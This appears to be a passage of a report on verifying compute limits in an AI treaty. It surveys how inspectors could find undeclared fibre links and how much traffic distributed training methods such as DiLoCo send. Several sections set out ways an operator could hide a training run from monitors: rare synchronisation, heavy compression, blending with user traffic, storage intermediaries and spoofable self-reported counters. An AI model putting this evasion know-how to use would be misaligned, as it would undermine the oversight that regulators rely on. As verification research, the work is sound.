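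Licences cover links that cross a coast or use the radio spectrum. *Futuristic 2025 Submarine Cable Map Unveils the Networks of Tomorrow* (Carlson, 2025) counts 597 submarine cable systems and 1,712 landings in service or under construction, all on a public map. A new cable needs a ship and a landing site, so the map is probably close to complete for commercial systems. It shows much less about who uses them. *Calypso's Voyage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 per cent of the companies studied lease all their submarine capacity, and a landing licence wouldn't normally name such tenants.

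*cISP* (2018) cites two public databases of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), one of radio licences and one of antenna structures. Searching them for undeclared links takes minutes, but it won't find laser links or radios in bands that anyone may use without a licence. The FCC also doesn't license the federal government's own transmitters.

Satellite images can show a fresh trench. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can make out details smaller than a metre, and a trench for a long cable disturbs a strip at least that wide. The images don't show whether the trench holds fibre or a water pipe, and grass can cover the strip within a season. They are more useful for deciding where to send inspectors, which is one way the International Atomic Energy Agency uses them.

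Laying a long cable involves surveyors, digging crews, technicians who join the fibres, and the owners of the land it crosses. Any of them may tell the verifier about a cable that appears in no record, especially if a whistleblower programme protects them, but she can't plan inspections around such tips.

Harack and colleagues think that states can use satellites and intelligence to learn broadly what a rival is doing, such as how it is investing in computing and power. A single fibre pair is much smaller, so it would be harder to detect.

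### How much fibre researchers have mapped

The best evidence on what public records can reveal comes from network research that was not done with a treaty in mind. *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015) maps the long-distance fibre of the United States. It counts a link as long-distance if it ran at least 30 miles, joined cities of at least 100,000 people, or had at least two providers on it.

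The researchers began with nine companies whose published maps gave the exact position of each cable. They checked those positions against permits, environmental reports, court settlements and lease agreements, which also showed which companies shared a conduit, the tube or trench that holds the fibre. Next they added eleven companies that published only the end points of their links, and provisionally placed each link along the nearest known road or railway. Finally they searched the public records again to correct those guesses.

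For example, Sprint's map showed a link between Los Angeles and San Francisco but not its route. The researchers searched online for the two cities, two company names and "fiber iru", and found a government filing showing that Sprint shared the route with AT&T, CenturyLink, Level 3 and Verizon.

The finished map has 273 cities, 2,411 links and 542 conduits. The eleven companies added in the third step used 347 conduits between them, and only 30 of those were new to the map. This is encouraging for a verifier because it suggests that a map of the main trenches fills up quickly, even though many companies use them. But some of the overlap may come from the method, because the researchers placed uncertain links along routes they already knew.

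The map is less complete on which companies use each conduit. Ninety per cent of the conduits are shared by at least two of the 20 companies, and 18 companies share one between Portland and Seattle. When Durairajan and colleagues compared the map with internet measurements, they inferred that another 13 companies use that conduit. A verifier could therefore know where every conduit runs without knowing every company that uses it.

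Durairajan and colleagues say their map is incomplete. It leaves out radio, satellite and the fine detail of fibre within cities, which is where two neighbouring data centres would connect. It also covers only telecoms companies, so it omits any fibre that Google, Microsoft or Meta had built for itself. They tried commercial map services too, but these typically covered five to seven national providers and didn't explain their sources.

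*Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) found that the conduit paths of 31 links were unknown. These were about 6 per cent of all links but 33 per cent of the fibre miles, because they were so long. Most ran east to west across the country. The share of miles is more relevant to someone looking for a connection between distant campuses. The paper also found many links whose lengths differed significantly from the published ones, partly because some pairs of cities have more than one route between them.

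Anderson (2022) extended the approach to the whole world with a database called iGDB, which contains 29,220 physical sites in 210 countries, 511 submarine cables and 8,323 land paths. Many companies treat the true routes of their cables as security secrets, so iGDB infers the land paths by joining each pair of places along the shortest route that follows known rights of way. This is adequate for estimating delays, but it can't reveal a cable that takes an unusual route.

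Anderson checked a single company, Cogent, and found more than 104 cities that the first version had missed. Anderson says that most internet traffic passes through private facilities that public sources are less likely to document, and government pressure on network companies will probably reduce what they publish.

An official register of ducts would save a verifier most of the work of finding undeclared links. Durairajan and colleagues note that an American broadband plan recommended collecting better data on poles, ducts and rights of way, and mentioned that Germany was already mapping its own.

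### What internet measurements add

Researchers also try to work out physical links from how the internet behaves. Their main tool, traceroute, sends packets that expire after one step, two steps and so on. The router where each packet expires usually replies, so the sender gets a list of routers along the way and the time each reply took.

Traceroute identifies the routers that reply to it, but not the cables between them. *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) therefore used iGDB's inferred fibre paths for the routes between cloud companies' data centres. This relied on the hypothesis that even companies with their own fibre often share conduits with others. A verifier would be looking for links that don't share a conduit, which are the exceptions to this hypothesis.

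Links are easier to trace under the sea, because few cables join any two coasts. Ramanathan and Abdu Jyothi (2023), in *Nautilus*, collected more than 100 million traceroutes and used eleven services to estimate each router's location. They rejected any location that would have required a reply to travel faster than light does in fibre. For example, most of the services placed one router in the United States, but it replied to a computer in Taiwan too quickly to be that far away. The researchers matched about 4.5 million links to submarine cables, and 91 per cent of active cables had at least one matched link.

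In one test, the researchers' best guess was the expected cable for 77 per cent of links, and a lower-ranked guess matched it for another 19 per cent. To check the results properly, they asked more than a dozen large carriers for data. Two American carriers replied, and both refused because the data were too sensitive.

Wang and colleagues improved on this by adding information about leases and overland routes. Cable operators confirmed 56 of the 66 matches they reviewed. Even so, software often makes two distant routers look like neighbours, and the router where traffic joins a submarine cable can be more than 1,300 kilometres inland.

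In *Disjoint in Name Only*, Sahoo and Acharya (2026) tested whether networks that depend on the same cable vanish from the internet together when it breaks. They looked for networks that withdrew their routes within the same minute around the time of five cable incidents in 2024. None of the 12 pairs they expected to do this did, while randomly shifted data produced a coincidence 44 per cent of the time. The signal is worthless at that level of detail, so a verifier shouldn't expect to discover shared fibre this way.

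The study was more successful with buildings and coasts. On each of twelve routes between continents, at least 31 per cent of the pairs of cable systems had landing points within 25 kilometres of each other. The study also found 153 pairs of network operators at one campus in Marseille, which means that 18 of its 47 operators had equipment there. A verifier checking intercontinental links therefore has a limited number of places to visit.

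These methods can help to confirm a declared internet connection, but they are close to useless for finding a dedicated cable. A private fibre between two campuses needn't carry any public internet traffic, so an outsider's traceroute wouldn't normally cross it. *The Revenge of Distance* reported in 2003 that internet traffic used only a small fraction of fibre capacity.

### Where the state owns the carriers

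The American maps exist because many parties with different interests built the network. Carriers had to apply to road authorities, bargain with railways and lease from one another. They also published maps to attract customers, and landowners sued over cables beside the tracks. Each step left a document outside the cable owner's control. Durairajan and colleagues say others could repeat their work anywhere in the world, but only with similar source materials.

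In China the state controls the three largest carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, as well as the authorities that approve digging for cables. The carriers surely have records of their links, because a carrier can't repair a network that it hasn't documented. But a verifier who asks one of them to confirm an operator's list is asking the government under inspection to confirm its own statement. Private ownership reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a government can order a private company to keep quiet.

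Outside records would be most useful for finding international links. Unlike a cable between two Chinese campuses, a cable between China and another country has a foreign end, often has foreign co-owners, and carries some traffic that outsiders can measure. Outside records are therefore weakest for domestic links, which matter most because a state that wanted to combine two sites secretly would presumably choose two on its own territory.

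The carrier's records would be more useful if the carrier had to commit to its duct database by hash, as the operator does with its route map. Inspectors could then open manholes along randomly chosen sections and compare the cables inside with the records, which could reveal a secret cable in an ordinary duct.

Inspecting a cable route requires access to manholes far from any AI site, and a state would probably exclude those near military bases. Where carriers are state-owned, it seems realistic to use paper records to decide where to dig and to rely on inspection for proof. If a state refused inspections along the route, the verifier would have only satellite images and informants, which are too incomplete to support a claim that she knows every link.

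### The smallest link that matters

The verifier has to search for every kind of link fast enough to let two sites train together. If a run needed tens of terabits per second, she could ignore everything except well-equipped fibre. The less bandwidth a run needs, the more kinds of link she has to look for.

| Slowest useful link | What could carry it | What the search has to add |
|---|---|---|
| 51.2 Tbit/s | A fibre pair with 64 fast modules at each end | Cable rooms, carriers' leases, amplifier sites on long routes |
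| 800 Gbit/s | One module at each end, or a leased wavelength | Every fibre and long-range module at the boundary |
| 2 to 5 Gbit/s | Also a good microwave or laser link, or a business internet line | Roofs, masts, windows and every internet contract |
| 40 Mbit/s | Also home broadband, a mobile modem or some satellite terminals | Every phone, alarm and lift line, and receivers that stay in place |
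| A few kbit/s | Also weak signals from the hardware itself | Enclosures, filters and jamming around the racks |

The third row shows the rate that Google DeepMind used across four regions. The fourth comes from Rahman, who calculates that a large run could use less than 40 megabits per second per node if each node had no more than 16 H100s. If figures like these hold for the runs that an agreement forbids, a search that finds every large fibre cable can still miss a link that such a run uses.

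An inspector doesn't have to look for every hidden link, no matter how slow. MIRI accepts a few kilobits per second of hidden capacity because so little data gets through. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model of 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, and one uncompressed 2-terabyte gradient would take about a century. MIRI says tolerating this makes the defences much cheaper than trying to block every bit. An agreement could likewise set a rate below which inspectors don't have to look, with some margin for better training methods.

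At a declared site, a threshold of 40 megabits per second is demanding but conceivable, because the verifier knows which building to inspect and can leave equipment there. The same threshold would not help find undeclared sites. The average American broadband line already uploads at 57 megabits per second, so the verifier could not tell from such a line what the building contains and would have to look for the chips instead.

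## How much traffic a distributed training run sends

Whether an inspector can stop at the fibre cables or has to check every phone line depends on how much data the sites exchange while they train. For two sites that each train a copy of the same model, the average rate in each direction is

$$\text{average rate} = \frac{P \times b \div c}{H \times s}$$

The numerator is the size of one update. $P$ is the number of parameters the sites exchange, $b$ is the number of bytes per parameter (usually two, sometimes four), and $c$ is the factor by which the operator compresses the update before sending it. The denominator is the time between exchanges. $H$ is the number of training steps between synchronisations, which is 1 in conventional training, and $s$ is the seconds per step. Multiplying the result by eight converts bytes per second to bits per second.

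An operator can lower the rate by changing any of the five terms. Training more slowly requires no new method. If each step takes twice as long, the rate halves and the run lasts twice as long.

The formula applies when an operator keeps a whole copy of the model at each site, so only updates cross the link. Google works this way, according to *multicluster training*, a researcher's web notes. Each of its "superpods" of chips holds one copy of the model, and the superpods train together within and across data centres. If an operator split a single copy between two campuses, the intermediate results of every calculation would also have to cross the link.

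With more than two sites, traffic also depends on how the sites exchange updates. If a central server averages the updates, each site still sends one update and receives one. If every site downloads every other site's update, each site in a group of 20 receives 19.

### A model with 671 billion parameters

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. (Their supervisor was Aaron Scher, a co-author of the 128-chip bandwidth cap, so their work is not an independent check on that proposal.) At two bytes per value, one gradient comes to 1.342 terabytes. They take 10 seconds per step as a reasonable order of magnitude and add the two directions together. In one direction, conventional training would send

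$$\frac{671 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \times 8\ \text{bits}}{1 \times 10\ \text{s}} \approx 1.07\ \text{Tbit/s}$$

If the sites synchronise every 500 steps instead, the average drops to about 2.1 gigabits per second. If they also compress each update 146-fold, it drops to about 15 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections.

The compression factor of 146 comes from a real run, Covenant-72B, but it seems to be relative to four-byte values. The same method compresses the two-byte values in this example about 73-fold, which makes the average data rate 29 megabits per second. The sites in that run also synchronised every 30 steps, not every 500, and their model was about a ninth the size of the one in this example. With 73-fold compression, synchronising the larger model every 30 steps would need about 490 megabits per second.

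All of these rates are calculated rather than measured. Combining 500 steps with very strong compression is unproven for a model with 671 billion parameters. The two savings may not multiply, because an update that covers 500 steps of separate training might lose more in compression than one that covers 30.

### Average and peak rates

A run that averages 2.1 gigabits per second may not send data at a steady rate. In the simplest kind of low-communication training, the sites train for 500 steps, or 83 minutes, without sending anything, then exchange all 1.342 terabytes while their chips sit idle. Over a 2.1-gigabit-per-second link, that exchange would take another 83 minutes, so the chips would be unused half the time.

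An operator with billions of dollars' worth of chips would want a much faster link. To keep the wait to 5 per cent of the training time, the exchange has to finish in 250 seconds, which requires a peak rate of about 43 gigabits per second, 20 times the average.

Conventional training likewise needs about 21 terabits per second, not 1.07, if the operator will wait only half a second after each 10-second step. A single pair of fibres with Meta's equipment can carry 51.2 terabits per second, so a company with its own fibre between two campuses has enough capacity for conventional training. It might still choose a low-communication method to cope better with delays and failures, or to hide the run.

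### DiLoCo and its successors

The best-known low-communication method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. All sites start from the same weights, $\theta^{(t-H)}$. Each site $m$ trains by itself for $H$ steps on its own share of the data and arrives at slightly different weights, $\theta_m^{(t)}$. It then works out how far it has moved:

$$\Delta_m = \theta^{(t-H)} - \theta_m^{(t)}$$

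The sites average these differences, and each uses a second optimiser to apply the average to the weights it started the round with. This optimiser treats the average as a gradient and adds some of the momentum from earlier rounds, which gives much better models than plain averaging of the weights. Each difference has as many entries as an ordinary gradient, so one exchange is no smaller than before, and the sites reduce traffic only by making fewer exchanges.

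However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and some of their work is lost in the averaging. Rahman models this loss as $\alpha \log_{10} H$, where $\alpha$ shrinks as models grow and is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. By that formula, synchronising every 500 steps wastes about 13 per cent of the computing, which an operator with something to hide could easily accept.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, tackled the peak rate with three changes:

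- The sites divide the model into fragments and synchronise them at different times. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, the first goes out at steps 100 and 200, and the second at steps 150 and 250.
- They keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later.
- They send each value in 4 bits instead of 16 or 32.

In a simulation, the streaming method let the chips spend 95 per cent of their time computing over links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Conventional training needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second respectively. The required rate hardly rises with model size under the streaming method because a bigger model takes longer over each step, which leaves more time to send the data. The simulation did not measure the quality of the resulting models. To test that, Douillard and colleagues trained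 real models of up to 4 billion parameters, with two copies in each run, and found no loss of quality from the 4-bit values.

The three changes depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to use only the second, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The sites kept training for five steps during each exchange but sent the whole model. Training broke down after about 900 steps when the sites synchronised every 100 steps, and after about 500 when they synchronised every 30. Overlaps longer than five steps also hurt the streaming method, which limits how long an exchange can run while training continues.

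*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which Google DeepMind used across four American regions. Each site sends its fragments to a central program, which needs no AI chips. The program combines whatever has arrived, without waiting for slow or broken sites, and sends the result back. A site that joins late or has been away for a long time first has to fetch the current weights and optimiser records from another site. Together these are about three times the size of the model.

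The tests synchronised each of 24 fragments once every 24 steps, so one fragment went out at every step. The engineers also made the fragments roughly equal in size, which keeps peak traffic close to the average. At these settings, with 4-bit values, the 671-billion-parameter model would send about 11 gigabits per second. For the 12-billion-parameter model of the four-region run, the formula gives between 2 and 8 gigabits per second if each step takes a second, depending on the precision of the values. The real run used 2 to 5, so the formula seems to be in the right range. In Douillard's simulation of training across eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second and conventional training needed 198.

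The evidence on quality covers models of up to 9 billion parameters, which did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones. However, too much compression makes a model less accurate. On a model with 2 billion parameters, 4-bit values raised the error by only 0.09 per cent, but 2-bit values raised it by 32 per cent.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the original DiLoCo on two servers with two GPUs each. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first conventionally and then with an exchange every 500 steps. The data sent between the servers fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The link went from carrying a constant 16 gigabits per second to being idle most of the time, with occasional bursts.

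### Training runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest training run so far in which participants communicated over the ordinary internet. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain recorded who contributed. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of 17 in each round.

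Their compression shows how an update can shrink so much. The method divides the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each. Every value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to give its position in the block:

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32\ \text{bits}}{64 \times (2 + 12)\ \text{bits}} \approx 146$$

The participant saves what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next update. That is presumably why 2-bit values worked here when plain rounding to 2 bits ruined the Google model.

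A compressed update was about 2 gigabytes. Each round had 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds for everything else, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. On these figures, a participant uploaded an average of about 12 megabits per second and downloaded about 200, because it had to fetch everyone else's updates. All of this traffic went through a commercial cloud storage service, so a verifier watching one participant would have seen traffic to a well-known storage company and not to the other participants.

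The connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues report don't quite fit their other figures. They say that no participant exceeded 110 megabits per second for uploads or 500 for downloads, but uploading a 2-gigabyte update at 110 megabits per second would take almost two and a half minutes, twice the reported 70 seconds. The limits may have applied to each GPU rather than each participant. This doesn't affect the average rates above, which follow from the size of the update and the length of the round.

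INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, trained a 10-billion-parameter model and synchronised every 100 steps. Each synchronisation took 8.3 minutes, and the chips were computing 82 per cent of the time. Synchronisation took about a seventh as long in the Covenant-72B run, even though the model was seven times as large.

Covenant-72B is still far from the frontier. It did roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained on almost twice as much text. It scored higher on a broad test of knowledge (67.1 against 65.6 per cent) and lower on a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). Rahman puts its total computing at $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP). Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 times as much. The strictest proposal, a treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is more than twice what this record internet run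 used.

Two studies by Epoch AI cover the opposite ends of this range. The one on power plants considers a training run across 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. By Rahman's summary, it concludes that such a run is technically feasible and would let developers get around the limits of the electricity grid. The other, by Jaime Sevilla, collects past runs that used distributed methods and projects how large they could become. A verifier could easily notice the buildings and fibre of joined data centres, but would still have to establish what crosses the fibre. Runs over the internet could use connections that would not attract attention, but so far they have been small.

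### What volume alone would reveal

To hide a training run, an operator would have to disguise its traffic as something else, most plausibly as answers to users. The run's traffic should therefore be compared with the traffic users normally cause. nacicankaya's figure of 600 gigabits per second for 200,000 GPUs equals about 1,500 tokens per second for each GPU, at 250 bytes per token.

Most of those 250 bytes are packaging. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume a much higher speed of up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, but count only 2 bytes per token. For 200,000 GPUs this gives 32 gigabits per second, about a nineteenth of the other estimate, even though the GPUs produce over six times as many tokens. An operator can, within reason, choose how much packaging to add to its answers, so it has some control over how much traffic a verifier would regard as normal.

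Images and video may change total traffic less than one would expect. In small tests, Sarbakysh and Moskvin generated an image every two seconds and measured peaks of 700 kilobytes per second. Scaled to 200,000 GPUs, that is roughly 300 to 600 gigabits per second, depending on how many of their four GPUs did the work. Short videos produced less traffic than images because the chips take so long to make each one.

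The table compares the larger estimate, 600 gigabits per second, with the 671-billion-parameter run at 10 seconds per step. The last column shows how many uncompressed copies of the finished model would equal the same amount of data.

| How the sites synchronise | Average each way | Share of estimated user traffic | Equivalent in model copies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.07 Tbit/s | 180% | 8,640 |
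| Every 24 steps, 4-bit values | 11 Gbit/s | 1.9% | 90 |
| Every 500 steps | 2.1 Gbit/s | 0.4% | 17 |
| Every 30 steps, compressed 73-fold | 490 Mbit/s | 0.08% | 4 |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 73-fold | 29 Mbit/s | 0.005% | 1 every 4 days |

A conventional run would nearly triple the large site's traffic, and a verifier with a simple byte counter would notice. She would not notice any of the other runs at that site, because user traffic surely varies by more than 2 per cent from hour to hour, and nobody outside the company can predict the total that accurately. Even without compression, the operator could bring the run's traffic below a tenth of the users' by reducing synchronisation to about once every 18 steps.

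Even a conventional run would be obvious only if the estimate of the site's ordinary traffic is roughly right. When costing the taps, nacicankaya allows for 100 times as much traffic. At that level, 60 terabits per second, a conventional run would add less than 2 per cent. Measurements at real sites would settle this, and an agreement would need them before it relied on traffic volume.

Counting bytes is much more useful on a private link between two campuses than on an internet connection. If the operator has declared the link for copying finished models, traffic equivalent to 17 or 90 copies a day needs an explanation. Four copies a day might pass for backups, and one every four days would look normal. But the operator could instead send the training updates over its internet connection, along with the answers to users.

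Counting traffic also works better at small sites, because they have less ordinary traffic that could hide a training run. A site with 256 GPUs should send its users about 0.77 gigabits per second, so an extra 11 gigabits per second would be obvious and an extra 0.49 would be suspicious. But so few GPUs would take far longer than 10 seconds per training step on a model this large, which would lower the run's traffic rate proportionally.

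### The cost of slower links

An operator that spreads a run over many small sites with ordinary internet connections pays for it in wasted computing. Rahman simulates how much. The imagined developer keeps every site small enough to escape registration under the treaty draft and wants to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers. The simulator looks for the cheapest way to do this at different connection speeds:

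| Connection of each site | Cost of the hardware |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | $12.9 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mbit/s | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | $2.79 billion |

Cutting bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second multiplies the cost by 2.4, which a determined company or government could afford. Cutting it from 100 megabits to 10 multiplies the cost by about 90. The number of sites grows by about the same factor, from a few dozen to more than 3,000, so many more people could report the operation. Delay hardly matters at any speed, because sending an update takes much longer than the signal takes to arrive.

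A limit on connection speed would therefore hurt such an operator only if it were well below ordinary broadband speeds. Rahman rejects speed limits because a fast connection costs very little compared with the chips, and slowing down everyone's broadband would be politically hopeless.

The developer also gets somewhat less for these costs than it might seem. Small sites have too little memory for a model of the ideal size, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. At 100 megabits per second, the resulting model is about as good as one from a well-planned run of $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in a single data centre.

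Rahman fitted the efficiency losses to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. The numbers are less certain for the simulated runs, which use models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the main check at a larger scale, confirmed that the chips can spend almost all their time computing. Its compression was so much better than Rahman had assumed that the simulator now uses 150-fold compression instead of 16-fold. But the biggest loss in the simulation comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data, and that run had only about 17 participants at a time, too few to be a good test of the loss with hundreds of copies.

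Rahman says that most of the extrapolations are pessimistic about the operator's chances, but lists three assumptions that favour the operator: it has all the text it needs, it can keep going undetected for up to two years, and all sites finish each round at the same time. The general finding that small sites on ordinary connections can exceed the thresholds in existing laws seems fairly safe at $10^{25}$ FLOP. The $2.79 billion figure is much less certain than the $12.9 million one, because it depends on thousands of sites and on splitting each copy of the model between them, which compounds the losses.

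Little of this applies to two large campuses linked by fibre. They need only two copies of the model, so averaging adds little overhead, and they have plenty of memory. Low-communication training would add far less overhead for them, relative to the size of the run.

### Reinforcement learning

The formula applies when every site computes gradients. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as math problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which is the same kind of computing as answering users. An operator could compute all the gradients at one campus and use the others only to generate text. Those campuses would send out text and periodically receive new weights instead of exchanging gradients.

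Suppose such a campus has 100,000 GPUs and generates text at the speed that nacicankaya assumes for users. It would produce about 150 million tokens a second, or 2.4 gigabits per second at 2 bytes per token. With the usual packaging, it would send 300 gigabits per second, the same as if it really were serving users, so the verifier could not distinguish the two cases by the volume of outgoing traffic.

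Incoming traffic is a clearer sign of training. Each new version of the 671-billion-parameter model is 1.342 terabytes, so receiving one every hour averages 3 gigabits per second, and receiving one every 10 minutes averages 18. A site that only serves users presumably needs new weights every few weeks, so a verifier who counts incoming bytes separately could notice 24 new models a day. The operator could respond by sending updates less often, or by sending only the compressed differences between versions. Whether the count is useful would depend on how rarely the operator can send updates before the training suffers.

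These calculations are rough, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin's bandwidth experiments tested only conventional training and DiLoCo. They say that limits on bandwidth may fail for reinforcement learning and for methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's weights. The latter methods reduce $P$ in the formula. If the sites train 1 per cent of the parameters, a conventional exchange at every step needs about 11 gigabits per second instead of 1,070. Rahman left reinforcement learning out of the simulation, arguing that it is easier to distribute than pretraining.

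It also weakens Scher and Thiergart's one-way rule, which would let data into a capped group of chips quickly but out only slowly, to prevent the group from exchanging gradients. A group that generates text for reinforcement learning receives a lot of data and sends very little, so it could work almost normally under the rule.

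## Telling a training run from other traffic by its pattern

At a large site, a low-communication training run adds less data than the normal hourly variation in user traffic, so a byte count won't reveal it. A verifier might still recognise the run by when its data move, in which direction, and between which places. Whether this works depends on how regular the exchange is and how much unrelated traffic has the same pattern.

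### Signs of training in traffic

Inside a cluster, training traffic is very regular because the chips repeat the same step thousands of times. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) shows that during a single step of training a model with 145 billion parameters, the chips alternate between sending and computing, in blocks whose timing stays the same throughout the run. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analyses a real run on 256 A100 GPUs and counts 65,870 occasions on which transfers competed for the same links, with only 1,488 distinct combinations among them. The traffic also comes in sharp bursts. In *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024), Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues trained a small image-recognition model on a test network and found that the peak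 rate over 5 milliseconds was more than 60 times the average.

Cloud engineers already use this regularity. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) identified which chips belonged to which job with 100 per cent accuracy, using one minute of flow records from a commercial training platform. Flow records contain addresses, sizes and times but no content. The method worked because chips in a job keep the same partners and exchange data at regular intervals. But the engineers already knew that the platform's customers were training models, so they only had to separate training jobs from one another, which is easier than separating training from backups or answers to users.

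A link between sites carries much less of this traffic, since most of the exchange stays inside each site. In the basic form of DiLoCo, only the synchronisation crosses, in one burst per round. The INTELLECT-1 run over the internet synchronised once every 38 minutes, according to Kryś and colleagues. To look for such a rhythm, the verifier can compare her traffic record with a copy of itself shifted by $k$ seconds. If $x_t$ is the number of bytes in second $t$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average, the two match to the degree

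$$r(k) = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(x_{t+k} - \bar{x})}{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2}$$

A value near 0 means the traffic at one moment is unrelated to the traffic $k$ seconds later. A peak at $k = 2{,}280$ would point to a 38-minute cycle.

Large runs last for weeks, so the verifier can average traffic over many cycles. For example, the 671-billion-parameter run that synchronises every 500 steps sends at about 43 gigabits per second for 250 seconds each time. Each burst adds 7 per cent to user traffic of 600 gigabits per second. If that user traffic varies at random by, say, 20 per cent from one cycle to the next, she can't pick out an individual burst. Averaging $n$ cycles divides the random variation by $\sqrt{n}$, so after 73 cycles, or about four and a half days, the variation falls to a third of the burst's size. This works only if the run keeps to its schedule and the user traffic has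 no similar rhythm.

Newer methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo spread the data exchange over every step, so an operator that adopted one to save bandwidth would stop producing bursts of traffic even if it wasn't trying to hide the training run.

Similar amounts of data flowing in both directions may also indicate a training run, since a backup flows almost entirely one way. This balance can disappear in larger groups. In the Covenant-72B run, for example, a participant downloaded about 17 times as much as it uploaded.

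Sites that synchronise with each other also tend to send data at the same time. A burst at one campus means little, but bursts that coincide at three campuses for a month would need an explanation. The verifier can spot the coincidence only if she has records from all three. Kryś and colleagues think comparing data volumes and internet addresses might expose a run split between several cloud providers, but that this will be difficult unless the providers share information.

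Finally, the sites in a joint run have to keep exchanging data with one another, so the end points of the traffic should stay fixed. A private fibre always has fixed end points, whatever it carries, so this sign is useful mainly on internet connections.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its size, direction or time of arrival. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) studies a system in which many devices train a shared model and send encrypted updates to a server. An eavesdropper on the connection could use these visible features to work out the general type of model and whether it was learning from text, audio or video. *FLARE* (2025) cites earlier work in which observers identified the websites people visited, even through Tor, a network built to hide that information.

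So bursts, the balance between directions, common timing and persistence are still visible in encrypted traffic. The end points are only partly visible, because every packet needs a visible delivery address, but that address may belong to an intermediary, such as the storage service that Covenant-72B's participants used.

Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026) say in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* that classifiers based on flow records remain effective under encryption, but much of the tutorial covers misleading experiments. One common mistake is leakage, where parts of the same recording end up in both the classifier's training and test data, so it can score well by recognising the recording. A verifier should want results from sites that played no part in building the classifier.

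### An experiment with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether a verifier could recognise training from traffic counts, without access to the content. They rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, and joined them with one 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server reported how much data the server had sent and received. It took a sample every 15 seconds, and their charts show five-minute averages.

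For ordinary training, the researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps on web text, and then a smaller model of a different design, Mixtral. For permitted work, they had one model answer text questions, a second generate images and a third generate five-second videos. Their DiLoCo run, with an exchange every 500 steps, imitated an operator that wanted to stay below the limit.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers, as reported | In bits per second |
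|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s | 16 to 24 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo | None, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s | Bursts of 1.2 to 1.6 Gbit/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB/s | 5.6 Mbit/s |
| Answering text questions | About 10 kB/s | 80 kbit/s |

(One of their charts puts ordinary training lower, at about 1 GB/s, which is still 100,000 times the traffic for text.)

Sarbakysh and Moskvin settled on two alerts. The first goes off if the rate stays above 1 megabyte (8 megabits) per second. The second goes off if more than 2 gigabytes cross the link within an hour. For steady traffic the hourly rule is stricter, because 1 megabyte per second adds up to 3.6 gigabytes in an hour. They also consider the hourly rule more reliable, since samples taken 15 seconds apart can miss short bursts.

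DiLoCo set off the alerts easily. Its bursts were 150 to 200 times the rate limit. At two bytes per value, a single update of an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabytes, eight times the hourly allowance. But loading a model onto the servers also exceeded the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending new models through a server that the verifier trusts.

The experiment supports the idea that training and answering users produce very different traffic on a quiet link. But it used small models, and the limit for images already looks tight, since traffic peaked at 70 per cent of it when the servers received one request every two seconds. The text model also fitted on one server. A copy of a model like DeepSeek's spans many servers, so an alert on every link between them would go off all day at a site that only answers users. The limit therefore has to apply to the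 traffic entering and leaving a whole copy of the model.

A more basic weakness is that the monitoring program runs on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and suggest it mainly as a way to build confidence within one country. They add that the hardware company Amodo has built a prototype limiter that uses processors on the network cards. They tested only the basic form of DiLoCo and say further advances could bring training below the limit.

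### The disagreement over monitoring internet traffic

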